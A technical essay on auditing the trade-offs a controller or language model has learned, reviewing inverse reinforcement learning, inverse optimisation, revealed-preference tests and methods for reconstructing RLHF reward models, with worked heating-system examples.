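DWPI's estimated weights are within 0.05 of the true weights in all four scenarios, but the ratios between them, which determine the trade-offs, are much less accurate. Under the true weights, the agent would take nine extra steps to avoid breaking a rule once, but under DWPI's estimate it would take only one. Lu and colleagues find DWPI 98 per cent better than the projection method by mean squared error, but that measure barely reflects this discrepancy because the weights on steps and rule-breaking are both small.

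The projection method gives no weight to collisions for an agent that goes out of its way to avoid them. The multiplicative method puts nearly all the weight on time in all four scenarios. The demonstrations were optimal, although Lu and colleagues attribute these results to randomness and imperfect demonstrations. Differences in units may partly explain them. The exponent in the printed formula contains the raw gap in returns, and time runs to many steps, while there are only one or two items or collisions. With five objectives and 100 rounds, falling 20 steps behind multiplies the weight on time by 27 in a single round, while falling one item behind multiplies the weight on items by only 1.18.

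DWPI's clearest miss came in the third test, Item Gathering, where an agent collects green, red and yellow items and a second agent wants only red ones. In the "Cooperative" scenario, the first agent's true weight on red items is 0.30, twice its weight on green or yellow. DWPI inferred 0.07 for red and 0.28 for each of the others, which reverses the order. It inferred almost the same weights for two other scenarios, "Fair" and "Generous", in which the agent does care less about red. The three policies may have earned similar returns, in which case no method based on returns could have separated them. Lu and colleagues don't report the returns, and the front is unknown, so we can't tell whether 0.07 lies within the revealed set. The "Generous" result can't be scored because the true weight on red is 0.00 in their description of the scenario and 0.11 in their results.

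The agent that produced the training data also produced all of these demonstrations. If that agent handles some weights badly, the network learns to recognise its particular mistakes and scores better on the test as a result. A controller from another vendor would make different mistakes. This hardly matters in Deep Sea Treasure, where every competent agent earns one of the same ten return vectors, but it could matter a great deal in the other two problems. Extra steps are also a mild imperfection, because they affect only the time objective and three quarters of the network's training data contained the same kind of noise.

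The 2024 version improves on part of this. The demonstrations still come from the same trained agent, but half of them now use a softened policy that discards the worst actions and chooses among the rest with probabilities that depend on their estimated value. For the two problems with unknown fronts, Lu and colleagues also compare returns instead of weights. They run the agent with the inferred weights and with the true ones, then measure the squared difference between the total rewards. By this measure, DWPI's error in Traffic is 95 per cent lower than the projection method's and 98 per cent lower than the multiplicative method's. In Item Gathering, it is about 75 per cent lower than both.

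They also tried describing a demonstration by how often the agent visits each position instead of by its total rewards. Rewards worked better in Deep Sea Treasure, but positions worked better in Traffic, where chance makes returns vary a lot even when the weights are fixed. This suggests that when a building controller's bills and temperatures depend heavily on the weather, an auditor may get steadier evidence from how often the controller keeps the building in each state.

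### A household with outside demonstrators

*Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-Objective Residential Energy Management* (Lu, Mannion and Mason, 2024) comes closer to a real audit because the demonstrators are not the trained agent. The setting is a home with its own renewable generation, simulated with real prices and consumption data. The only decision is when to run a one-kilowatt washing machine. Running it between midnight and 7 a.m. counts toward comfort because the clothes are ready in the morning. Running it in the middle of the day is usually cheaper. Three simulated users follow fixed schedules. The researchers train an agent for each inferred set of weights and compare a week of results. Higher numbers are better in both columns.

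| User | Inferred weight on comfort | User's cost and comfort scores | Agent's cost and comfort scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always maximises comfort | 0.74 | −22.75, 18 | −22.22, 17 |
| Always saves cost | 0.21 | −22.15, 0 | −20.40, 0 |
| Mixture | 0.56 | −22.09, 12 | −21.64, 14 |

The estimated weights are in the right order, but the researchers claim only qualitative accuracy because the Pareto front is unknown. The first user cares only about comfort, yet the estimated weight on comfort is 0.74. Averaging over a wide range of weights that share the same best schedule would produce a moderate estimate like this.

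The last two columns are more informative than the weights. The agent beats the mixture user on both objectives, and it beats the cost-saving user on cost while matching the comfort score. So no positive weights can make either user's schedule optimal, but the network still produced weights for both, and nothing in its output indicated a problem.

Lu and colleagues attribute the agent's lower comfort in the first row to the weight that the estimate leaves on cost. But the agent also scores lower overall at the estimated weights (0.26 on cost and 0.74 on comfort), with 6.8 against 7.4 for the user's schedule. An agent that was optimal for those weights would have scored at least as high as the user. This one may have fallen short because it trained on a single day of data. Similar returns are therefore weak evidence that the weights are right, unless the auditor also knows how close the comparison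 agent is to optimal.

### Choosing the weights with the least regret

Return matching can wrongly reject weights near the boundaries between policies. At a weight of 0.68 on comfort, policy A is best, and its returns are far from those of B. But B scores only 0.12 points less than A at that weight, so a slightly imperfect controller with a true weight of 0.68 could easily end up at B. An auditor who required the returns to match would then reject the true weight.

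*Inverse optimisation* measures the loss instead of the distance. It starts from an observed decision and looks for the goal that comes closest to making it optimal. For a policy π and known objectives, the auditor chooses w to minimise the largest regret:

minimise over w: the largest value of w·(v(π′) − v(π)) over all alternatives π′

Finding the weights that minimise π's regret against a list of alternatives is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly. If the smallest regret is zero, π is optimal for those weights. Otherwise, the smallest regret measures how far π is from being optimal for any weights.

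Two policies illustrate this. D, from the earlier example, scores (3, 7.5) and has an empty revealed set. P, a new policy, scores (6, 5), which is worse than B on both objectives.

| Weight on comfort | Best policy | Regret of D | Regret of P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | C | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 0.36 (4/11) | B and C tie | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.50 | B | 1.25 | 1.0 |
| 0.67 (2/3) | A and B tie | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.80 | A | 4.1 | 2.2 |

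D's regret is smallest only at a weight of 4/11, whereas P's is 1 at every weight from 4/11 to 2/3, because B beats P by one point on each objective and the weights add up to one. In both cases, the auditor should report the regret along with any weights. The auditor needs a map of the front to tell whether the remaining regret comes from an inefficient controller or from a gap in the front.

To decide how much regret is acceptable, the auditor can use the vendor's algorithm to train several controllers for known weights and compute their regrets. If these regrets are about 0.5, D is unremarkable.

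The size of the regret depends on the units. If the auditor measures saving in units a tenth of the size, P misses ten points of saving instead of one, and the regret is smallest where saving has the least weight. Within B's range, that is a single weight, equivalent to 2/3 in the old units, so the change of units has turned a range into a precise-looking estimate. Measuring regret as a share of the best available return avoids this, at least for scores with a meaningful zero. D then falls short by 8 per cent and P by 15. Even so, P's shortfall varies only from 15 to 16 per cent across B's range, so the auditor should report all the weights within the tolerance, not just the one with the smallest shortfall.

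A missing alternative distorts the result more. If the auditor had never discovered B, D would look perfectly optimal for weights from 0.45 to 0.52, a range that doesn't include 4/11. The computed regret is always a lower bound, since adding an alternative can only raise it. A sensible procedure is to solve for w, train a new policy for that w, add it to the list and solve again until the new policies stop changing the answer. Each round takes as much training as a round of return matching, but the auditor can reuse the list for the next controller.

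The two approaches are closely related because each round of the multiplicative update moves downhill on the largest regret. That regret is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of w, and its slope in the direction of each weight is v_n(π_w) − v_n(π), the same gap the update uses. For D, the update's guesses end up moving back and forth around 4/11 without ever matching D's returns. For P, they stop at the first weight for which B is optimal, because B leads P by the same amount on both objectives.

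*A proof of convergence of inverse reinforcement learning for multi-objective optimization* (Kitaoka and Eto, 2023) also treats the task as inverse optimisation. It proves convergence for a gradient-descent rule that moves the weights back into the permitted set whenever they leave it. *A proof of imitation of Wasserstein inverse reinforcement learning for multi-objective optimization* (2023) proves that the learner's rewards can match the expert's after finitely many rounds. A trained network only approximates the best policy for each guess at the weights, so these guarantees apply to a real controller only to the extent that training finds that policy.

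### One set of weights for several decision-makers

A poor fit may also mean that the data come from more than one set of weights. Dong and Zeng (2018), in *Inferring Parameters Through Inverse Multiobjective Optimization*, give an example in which ignoring this reverses the conclusion. Many people each choose a point in the triangle with corners (0, 0), (−0.2, 1.2) and (1.2, −0.2). They all want both coordinates to be small but disagree about which matters more. Their choices are spread evenly over the outer halves of the two edges that meet at (0, 0).

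An analyst who treats these choices as noisy versions of one decision will average them and get (0.375, 0.375). This point is inside the triangle, so it is optimal only for someone who doesn't care about either coordinate. If the analyst requires a boundary point, the closest is (0.5, 0.5), on the far edge. That point is optimal for someone who wants both coordinates to be large, which is the opposite of what everyone wanted.

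Something similar can happen with a heating system. Suppose the operators set the comfort weight to 0.8 for half of the winters in the log and 0.2 for the other half, so that the system ran policy A and then policy C, each optimal for its own weights. The average return is (5, 5), and the least regret is 1.36, at a comfort weight of 4/11. An auditor who pooled the winters would wrongly conclude that the system ran a single wasteful policy that gives more weight to saving energy than to comfort.

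Dong and Zeng address this by modelling several objectives explicitly and recovering the distribution of preferences over them from many noisy decisions. They show that the problem is related to K-means clustering, a standard method of grouping data around a few centres. For an audit, an easier precaution is to split the logs at every known change of settings or software before fitting anything.

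They also describe a 2014 study in which Chan and colleagues infer the weights of several linear criteria from a single, possibly imperfect decision. This is closer to the audit problem because the objectives are known and only their weights are missing. In a demonstration on cancer therapy, treatments planned with the inferred weights were clinically acceptable. This is good evidence that the weights were useful, but it doesn't establish that they were behind the original treatment, since quite different weights can lead to acceptable plans.

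### Testing whether any fixed preference fits

If no weights explain a controller's behaviour in several situations, it might still be pursuing a consistent goal that isn't a weighted sum. Economists have a test for this kind of consistency. In 1967 Sydney Afriat worked out when purchases made at different prices are consistent with a shopper who always maximises the same utility function. His theorem assumes nothing about the function's form except that more of each good is better.

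The test checks a shopper's choices for contradictions. If the shopper bought bundle X when Y was affordable, X must be at least as good as Y. If Y would also have left money over, X must be strictly better, because the shopper could have bought Y and something extra. A fixed utility function can explain the choices exactly when these comparisons contain no cycle with a strict step.

In an audit, bundles become return vectors, and the slope of the front takes the place of prices. In an invented example, the heating system can reach any combination of comfort x and saving y with 2x + y ≤ 20 in cold winters, and any with x + 2y ≤ 20 in mild ones. Comfort is therefore four times as expensive, in terms of saving, in a cold winter. Two controllers have run in both kinds of winter:

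| | Cold winters | Mild winters |
|---|---|---|
| Controller 1 | (8, 4) | (4, 8) |
| Controller 2 | (5, 10) | (10, 5) |

Controller 1 fails the test. In cold winters it chose (8, 4) over (4, 12). Since (4, 12) is better than (4, 8), its goal must rank (8, 4) above (4, 8). In mild winters it chose (4, 8) over (8, 6). Since (8, 6) is better than (8, 4), its goal must also rank (4, 8) above (8, 4). No goal that rewards both comfort and saving can explain both choices.

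Controller 2 passes, since neither of its choices was available in the other kind of winter. But no fixed weights can explain both choices, because its choice in cold winters is optimal only for a comfort weight of 2/3 and its choice in mild winters only for 1/3. A controller that always maximises the product x · y would make the same choices, yet an auditor who looked only at weights would report that Controller 2's priorities shift with the weather.

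Afriat's theorem also provides a way to run the test by computer. Write p_t for the prices in situation t and x_t for the choice made there. The choices are consistent if and only if there are numbers U_t and positive numbers λ_t such that, for every pair of situations s and t,

U_s ≤ U_t + λ_t · p_t·(x_s − x_t)

This is again a linear programme. U_t is the utility of the choice in situation t, and λ_t · p_t acts as a set of local weights there. Fixed weights are the special case in which the local weights are the same in every situation.

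Choices are often almost consistent, and Afriat's efficiency index measures how close they come. It is the largest fraction by which the analyst can multiply every budget, when comparing each choice with its alternatives, so that no contradictions remain. For Controller 1 the index is 0.8, because in each case the alternative it rejected would have used 16 of the 20 available units.

Passing the test can be weak evidence of a fixed goal, because contradictions can arise only if the fronts in different situations cross. A controller with one season of data passes automatically. The classic theorem also assumes straight-line budgets. With curved fronts, a cycle still rules out every fixed goal, but the linear programme needs changing. Like any comparison between environments, the test assumes that the controller has optimised for each situation.

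### When the objectives are unknown as well

So far the auditor has known how to compute each objective. If a vendor keeps the objectives' formulas secret, the auditor has to infer the objectives and the weights together, which adds an ambiguity that more data can't remove. Behaviour depends on the product of weights and objectives, so doubling the comfort reward and halving its weight leaves behaviour unchanged. With two unknown objectives, the auditor can also replace them with two different mixtures of themselves and adjust the weights to compensate. Observing several controllers that share the objectives but differ in their weights doesn't resolve this, because the same replacement works for all of them. The auditor needs outside information that ties each inferred objective to something recognisable.

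*Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (Kim, Yoo and Woo, 2024) starts from the logs of two experts, each of whom strongly favours a different objective, such as driving speed or energy efficiency. The method first infers a separate reward function for each expert. It then looks for new reward functions at chosen distances between these two, trains a policy for each, and repeats the process between neighbouring reward functions until the gaps are small. The distance measure ignores reward differences that don't affect behaviour, such as potential-based shaping, and bounds the regret of the resulting policies. Finally, one model learns to imitate all the policies, with the desired preference as an input.

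The evaluation uses hypervolume, the size of the region of returns that the policies dominate. On a simulated car, the full method reached 5.89, against 6.06 for the reference front and 5.01 for the best earlier method compared. On a simulated swimmer, the corresponding figures were 4.96, 5.60 and 3.86. These numbers measure how well the method generates policies, which is its purpose. An auditor could use the same idea to locate a controller between two reference controllers, one that strongly favours comfort and one that strongly favours saving energy. This would give the controller's position between the two, not an exchange rate in kilowatt-hours per degree-hour.

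Methods that learn from several experts assume that they all share the same objectives. *Learning from Diverse Experts* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) infers a vector of rewards for each expert and penalises differences between the vectors, so that disagreements between the experts have to appear in their weights. Some demonstrations are labelled with the expert's preferences, and a separate network predicts the preferences for the rest. The paper reports near-expert performance when all the demonstrations are labelled, and competitive performance when the labels are few and noisy. In an audit, the labelled demonstrations would come from controllers whose configured weights are known, and a vendor might be willing to supply a few.

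Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022) had earlier developed MORAL, which combines demonstrations of different social norms and maintains a probability distribution over the weights. They tested it on a simulated delivery task and a simulated emergency. A distribution suits an audit better than DWPI's single estimate because its width shows how uncertain the weights remain after observing the behaviour.

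The weights can also be recovered from human judgements. Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, study how many comparisons between pairs of behaviours this takes when the answers are noisy. For d objectives and an error of ε, the number grows in proportion to d/ε², so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. The result requires the compared behaviours to differ in every direction of the objective space, which rules out linearly dependent objectives.

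Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, start by naming the values that matter in a given setting. From observations and demonstrations, they learn reward functions that define each value and the weight each agent gives it. They evaluate this in two simulations, one of firefighters and one of drivers choosing routes on a road network modelled on Shanghai's. The reward functions are especially hard to learn in the firefighter simulation. In the driving simulation, the weights are hard to learn because a route that is good on one value tends to be good on others. The same problem could arise with comfort and air quality in a building where more ventilation improves both.

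Some apparent weights may actually be hard limits. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) addresses this case for experts who share the same measurable task features but each have their own weights on them. If ten controllers with very different energy bills all keep carbon dioxide below the same level, they more likely share a constraint than happen to have the same preference for fresh air.

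## Estimating the weights from individual choices

A return vector reduces a whole winter to two numbers, but the office controller makes thousands of decisions a year, many of which trade comfort against energy. An auditor who can see those decisions and work out what each alternative would have led to can estimate the weights directly from them. Economists similarly estimate what commuters will pay to save ten minutes by looking at who takes the fast train and who takes the cheap bus.

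### From probabilities to exchange rates

Let Q(s, a) be the vector of expected discounted rewards, one entry per objective, that follow if the controller takes action a in state s and then carries on as usual. The weighted value of the action is w·Q(s, a). The noisy behavioural model from earlier, here called the *noisy-choice model*, then has the form

π(a|s) = exp(β w·Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β w·Q(s, b))

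The sum runs over all available actions, so the probabilities add up to one. The number β sets how reliably the policy picks the better action. At β = 0 it picks at random, and at very high β it almost always picks the best action.

To compare two actions in the same state, divide one probability by the other. The denominators cancel, and taking the logarithm gives the *log-odds*:

log [π(a|s) / π(b|s)] = β w·(Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)) = β w·ΔQ

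The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the differences between the two actions, where the coefficient for each objective is β times its weight. Doubling β and halving every weight leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so behaviour determines only the product βw. The ratio of two coefficients is the exchange rate between the two objectives, and it doesn't depend on β because β cancels.

For example, an invented heating system decides early each morning whether to preheat the building or wait.

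| | Discomfort avoided by preheating | Extra energy used | Probability of preheating | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild morning | 1 degree-hour | 2 kWh | 60% | 0.4 |
| Cold morning | 2 degree-hours | 3 kWh | 77% | 1.2 |

Write c for the coefficient on a degree-hour and e for the coefficient on a kilowatt-hour. Then

c − 2e = 0.4 and 2c − 3e = 1.2

which gives c = 1.2 and e = 0.4. The system values a degree-hour at 3 kWh. If the weights have to add up to one, they are 0.75 on comfort and 0.25 on energy, and β is 1.6.

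A noisier copy of the system might preheat on 55 per cent of mild mornings and 65 per cent of cold ones. Its coefficients are 0.6 and 0.2, half the original's, but the exchange rate is still 3. An auditor who compared only the comfort coefficients would wrongly conclude that the copy gives comfort half the priority.

The differences in Q usually come from a simulator. The auditor starts from a logged state, forces one action, lets the policy run from there, and records the degree-hours and kilowatt-hours. The auditor then does the same for the other action, and repeats both over many runs of weather. If the policy's action probabilities are available, the auditor can regress the log-odds on these differences. If only logs are available, the auditor finds the coefficients that make the logged actions most probable, which for two actions is ordinary logistic regression. Random error in the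 simulated differences tends to pull the coefficients towards zero. If comfort is harder to predict than energy use, its coefficient usually shrinks more, and the estimated exchange rate is too low.

### What happens if the auditor fixes β

If the logs contain only mild mornings, we have only one equation, β(3w − 2) = 0.4, for two unknowns, β and the weight on comfort, w.

| Assumed β | Weight on comfort | kWh per degree-hour |
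|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.00 | unlimited |
| 0.57 | 0.90 | 9 |
| 1.6 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 2.3 |
| very large | just above 0.67 | just above 2 |

Every row fits the data perfectly, so an auditor who sets β to a convenient value in effect chooses the weight too. Data from cold mornings reveal a wrong choice, because the two kinds of morning offer different trade-offs, 2 kWh per degree-hour and 1.5. With β at 4, the weight of 0.70 predicts preheating on 88 per cent of cold mornings, but the system preheats on only 77 per cent. More mornings with the same trade-off would not help to tell the rows apart, which is one reason for auditors to construct situations of their own.

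### Policies that hardly ever vary

Many deployed controllers always take the action they rank highest. Suppose the heating system preheats on every mild and every cold morning, but always waits on a third kind of morning, when preheating would avoid 1 degree-hour for 4 kWh. Coefficients of 12 and 4 fit these choices well, 120 and 40 fit better, and 250 and 100 fit practically as well as 120 and 40, although they imply a different exchange rate. The fit keeps improving as the coefficients grow, so there is no best estimate. Statistical software will still report an estimate, but it depends on where the search stopped or on a built-in penalty against large coefficients.

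The data do establish a set of inequalities. Preheating on mild mornings requires c > 2e, and waiting on the third kind requires c < 4e, so the exchange rate lies between 2 and 4 kWh per degree-hour. These are the inequalities behind the revealed set, applied to single decisions. The bounds can be tight if the log is varied enough. If a controller always preheats at 2.9 kWh per degree-hour and never at 3.1, its exchange rate is well determined even without noise.

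An auditor with query access can sometimes see the action probabilities a controller computes, even if it always takes the most probable action. How informative these probabilities are depends on how the controller was trained. Some algorithms add a bonus for randomness to the reward. The optimal policy then has exactly the exponential form, with β set by the size of the bonus (the values then include future bonuses too). In other controllers, the spread of probabilities may just be left over from exploration during training.

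### A distribution over the weights

Like MORAL, Bayesian inference produces a distribution over the weights instead of a single estimate. It starts from a *prior*, a distribution over the unknowns before seeing any data, and multiplies it by the probability of the observed actions to get a *posterior*. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, gave β a prior of its own instead of fixing it, so doubt about the noise carries over into doubt about the reward. Their basic procedure samples from the posterior as follows:

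1. Draw a reward function and a value of β from their priors.
2. Work out the value of every action under that reward, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards, and from these values the noisy policy.
3. Compute the probability of the observed actions under that policy.
4. If this is higher than for the current draw, move to the new one. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two, and otherwise count the current draw again.

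They ran 10,000 rounds and discarded the first 2,000. (Their printed algorithm also divides by the prior density in step 3. Their own derivation doesn't support that, and an auditor who implements the method should leave it out.)

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis infer a separate reward for every state and action. An auditor who already knows the objectives can instead draw weights on them in step 1. With data from mild mornings alone, the posterior would spread along the whole curve in the table above. Adding cold mornings would concentrate it around a weight of 0.75. The draws also give probabilities that a point estimate can't, such as the probability that the controller's trade-off is at least the configured 5 kWh per degree-hour.

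For a deterministic policy, the posterior mostly reproduces the prior within the bounds, much as DWPI's estimates depend on the choice of training weights. For the range of 2 to 4 kWh, the median is 2.75 kWh if all weights are equally likely beforehand, and 3 kWh if all exchange rates are.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested the method on randomly generated decision problems and mazes, 100 of each, with known rewards and noisy demonstrators. They computed the best policy for the inferred reward and measured how much value it lost under the true one. It lost less than the demonstrator did, even when the demonstrator was nearly optimal, because the model had attributed some of the demonstrator's actions to noise. Of three earlier methods, one based on multiplicative weights performed almost as well as the demonstrator but no better, and the other two often did worse. However, the demonstrators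 had exactly the kind of noise that the method assumes, and a policy can lose little value even when the inferred weights are inaccurate.

Step 2 also takes a lot of computation, because it solves the whole control problem again for every draw. That is feasible for a small maze but not for a large building. One alternative is to use the differences in Q under the policy's own future behaviour, as in the regression above, since these don't depend on the weights. Another is to train one agent for all weights in advance, as DWPI does.

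### Using a weight-conditioned policy as the choice model

Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023), in *Promptable Behaviors*, took the second route before anyone applied these methods to auditing language models. Their robot looks for objects in simulated houses and has five objectives: saving time, taking a short path, exploring the house, seeing many objects and staying safe. A single network takes the five weights as an input. Given a person's demonstration, they look for the weights that make its actions most probable:

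maximise over w: Σ_t log π(a_t | s_t ; w)

The search adjusts only five numbers, so it is quick. It starts from several points and averages the results, but if two different sets of weights explain the demonstration, their average may explain it worse than either.

The method needs neither Q nor β, because the network supplies the probabilities. But the network's own noise level takes the place of β, so a demonstrator who is more or less noisy than the network can bias the weights, just as a wrong β does.

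From one human demonstration, the inferred weights had a cosine similarity of 0.707 with weights chosen by experts, where 1 means that the two sets of weights have the same proportions. This is less impressive than it sounds, because equal weights on all five objectives would also score 0.707 if the experts had put 0.6 on one objective and 0.1 on each of the others. Asking people to compare behaviours worked better, with a similarity of 0.935 from 25 comparisons between pairs of trajectories and 0.897 from 500 comparisons between single trajectories. When participants judged which of two resulting trajectories suited a scenario, they picked the intended one 55.6 per cent of the time for weights from demonstrations and 65 per cent for weights from the 25 comparisons, where chance is 50 per cent.

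For an audit, the demonstration would be the log of the controller under test. As with DWPI, a controller from another vendor may behave in ways that the network does not.

### Auditing a language model's training objective

For a language model, the prompt is the state and the whole completion is the action. A single answer has no later consequences in this setup, so its value equals its reward. There are too many possible completions to list, so auditors compare samples from two versions of a model, one before and one after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a model to produce text that a separate reward model scores highly.

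Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, produced the later version themselves, with an existing toxicity classifier as the reward, so they knew what the audit ought to find. It proceeds in five steps:

1. Give both versions the same prompts and collect a completion of about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) from each. The later version's completion, o⁺, counts as preferred to the earlier one's, o⁻.
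2. Turn each completion into a list of numbers, φ(o), by averaging the model's internal representation of the text. The reward is θ·φ(o), where θ is unknown.
3. Model each preference with the *Bradley–Terry likelihood*, P(o⁺ preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α θ·(φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻)))).
4. Starting from a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, approximate the posterior by a mean and a variance for each entry of θ.
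5. Split the data into five rounds, with the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.

The likelihood is the noisy-choice model for two options, with α in place of β. Fixing α does less harm here than in the heating example because the entries of θ don't have to add up to one, so they can absorb any change of scale.

They repeated the exercise with a reward for helpfulness. The *AUROC* in the table is the probability that the inferred reward ranks a randomly chosen good text above a bad one, so random ranking would score 0.5.

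| | Toxicity, Llama-3.2-1B | Toxicity, Llama-3.1-8B | Helpfulness, Llama-3.2-1B | Helpfulness, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly | 75.2% | 77.3% | 72.5% | 72.9% |
| AUROC on single texts | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Log-determinant of the posterior | −897 | −1,285 | −778 | −1,184 |

About 75 per cent of pairs is not necessarily a poor result, because both versions often produce harmless text, and in those cases even the true reward may be higher for the earlier version's completion.

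The *log-determinant* measures the volume of the posterior and falls as the posterior narrows. It fell in every round, which Bou and colleagues interpret as growing identifiability. This is weak evidence, because with this likelihood and approximation, a properly fitted round can only reduce the variance of each entry of θ, whatever the new data look like. The approximation also treats the entries as independent. If two features always rise and fall together, like energy and cost under a flat tariff, it would still reduce the variance of both entries and understate the ambiguity.

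Their comparison raises a similar doubt. Five rounds gave a log-determinant of −897 and a single round gave −196, although the single round ranked slightly more pairs correctly (76.0 per cent). Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive at once or in batches, so the gap must come from extra data or from the approximation. The values also aren't comparable between models, because the smaller Llama's internal representation has 2,048 entries and the larger one's has 4,096. If φ uses all of them, the larger model's posterior has narrowed less per entry (−0.31 against −0.44), even though its total log-determinant is lower.

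Adding irrelevant keywords, as a test for shortcuts, made the inferred reward more uncertain. The variance of the reward distinguished outputs with added keywords from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.63 to 0.71 for the average inferred reward and at most 0.58 for the toxicity classifier's score. The variance also had a correlation of 0.989 with a text's distance from the training data. Much of this correlation follows from the formula, since the variance of a linear reward is a sum of squared features, each multiplied by the variance of its coefficient, which is already a kind of distance from the average text. High variance is a useful warning that the audit is extrapolating, but it doesn't establish that the model relies on the keyword.

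Finally, they retrained the original model on the inferred reward. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". From the second round on, completions were coherent, and toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true classifier. This test is better evidence than the narrowing posterior because a bad reward led to visibly bad behaviour. But like matching returns, it can't establish that the inferred reward is the one used in training, since a different reward can reproduce the same behaviour.

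### Better predictions, less faithful rewards

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, concentrate on the pairs that the inferred reward gets wrong or scores almost equally. They add a second component to the reward for these pairs and require a larger gap between the two completions. Either the true toxicity labels or the size of the gap can identify the difficult pairs. With 20,000 pairs from Pythia-410M, a small language model, the results were:

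| Method | AUROC | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (maximum entropy) | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware, using true labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware, using gaps | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The distance ignores differences of scale and offset and ranges from 0 to 2. The paper's text reports the lowest distance for the version that uses gaps, but its table lists a higher distance for that version than for the standard method. By the table's figures, the reward that classifies best is further from the true reward than the standard method's is. A possible reason is that the true reward is almost the same for some pairs of completions, so requiring a large gap between them pushes the estimate away from it. Patel and colleagues prove that the extra constraints shrink the set of possible rewards, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the true reward stays in the set.

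Retraining gives another ranking. On a different small model, toxicity fell to about 6 per cent with a failure-aware reward, 9 per cent with a standard one and 4 per cent with the true reward. An auditor with only the classification and retraining scores would not detect the problem shown in the table.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, test reconstruction against five known reward models. Their method derives from what RLHF does in theory. Training usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and with that penalty the ideal result is

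π_new(o|p) ∝ π_old(o|p) · exp(β R(p, o))

where p is the prompt, R is the reward and β is one over the strength of the penalty. They show a network one response from the new model and four from the old, and train it to pick out the new one. To do this perfectly, the network has to score each response by βR, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. With a single old response, the likelihood is the Bradley–Terry formula again.

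Rank correlations between the inferred and the true reward ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, although the paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum. With GPT-4 as judge, models retrained on the inferred reward won 45.8 to 49.2 per cent of comparisons against the original RLHF models, where 50 per cent would mean no detectable difference. A method that learns from the pairs without building a separate reward did slightly better, winning 49.6 per cent compared with an average of 48.1 per cent for the inferred reward. A near-even win rate is therefore stronger evidence that the pairs contain enough information to copy the behaviour than that the inferred reward is right.

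### From learned features to named objectives

None of these audits yields a trade-off, because the entries of φ are internal quantities without names or units. The ratio of entry 17 to entry 902, for example, is not an exchange rate. Bou et al. and Patel et al. both leave audits of several objectives to future work.

Beigi and colleagues break the inferred reward down into many features, each with a fixed coefficient, only a few of which are active in any one text. For a model that had learned to write at excessive length, they found 22 suspicious features. GPT-4o then labelled the features from the texts that activated them most, and the labels fell into groups such as restatement, unnecessary caveats and padding. Finding the features requires about 100 to 500 known bad examples. The coefficients give reward per unit of activation, so an auditor would still have to convert them into something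 measurable, such as reward per hundred words.

It is simpler to start from measurable objectives. If the reward is w·r, with known scores r for each objective, the formula for RLHF implies that training changes the log-odds of two completions o and o′ by

β w·(r(p, o) − r(p, o′))

An auditor who can obtain the completions' probabilities under both versions can regress this change on the differences in score. If the coefficients are 0.8 per point of helpfulness and 0.2 per hundred words, training rewarded four hundred extra words as much as one extra point of helpfulness. An auditor who has samples instead of probabilities can get the same coefficients from the Bradley–Terry likelihood by replacing φ with r. Hwang and colleagues had already used the likelihood in that form, with the robot's five objectives, to learn from people's comparisons.

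The estimate would describe the trade-off in the change that training made, which may differ from the trade-off in the finished model because the original model had its own tendencies. The estimate would also depend on a complete list of objectives and on training that came close to the ideal. The *IR³* tests give some reason to expect difficulties, since ArmoRM-8B, the only one of the five reward models built from several objectives, scored lowest on every measure of reconstruction.

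### Choices between two labelled options

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, avoid learned features by stating the objectives in the question. They describe two investment portfolios by their expected returns and standard deviations, and ask a model to answer with the single token A or B. They test twelve models that answer without reasoning first, including versions of Llama, Qwen, GPT-4o and Claude.

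A language model computes a score for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities with the exponential formula. For a single token, then, the form of the noisy-choice model is a fact about the software. What remains an assumption is that the scores depend on the portfolios through a simple utility, for which Buchanan and Foster use

V = μ − b(σ² + μ²)

Here μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation and b is the model's aversion to risk. The difference between the scores for A and B is β times the difference in V. Regressing the score difference on the differences in μ and in σ² + μ² therefore gives the coefficients β and −βb, and dividing the second by the first and reversing the sign gives b. The researchers read the scores directly for the seven models with public weights and estimated the coefficients from repeated answers for the other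 five.

All twelve models were averse to risk, with b between 0.0031 (Qwen 3 8B) and 0.0114 (Ministral 3 8B). If the standard deviation of a portfolio with an expected return of 10 per cent rises from 30 to 35 per cent, an extra return of about 1.1 points compensates for this in Qwen's case and about 5.2 points in Ministral's.

The results also show how differences in β can be mistaken for differences in preferences. Gemma 4 has a β of 1.48, and Llama 3.1 8B has a β of 0.039. Gemma's raw coefficient on risk, βb, is about 17 times larger than Llama's, even though its b is less than half as large (0.004 against 0.009). Comparing the raw coefficients would therefore rank the two models in the wrong order by the weight they place on risk.

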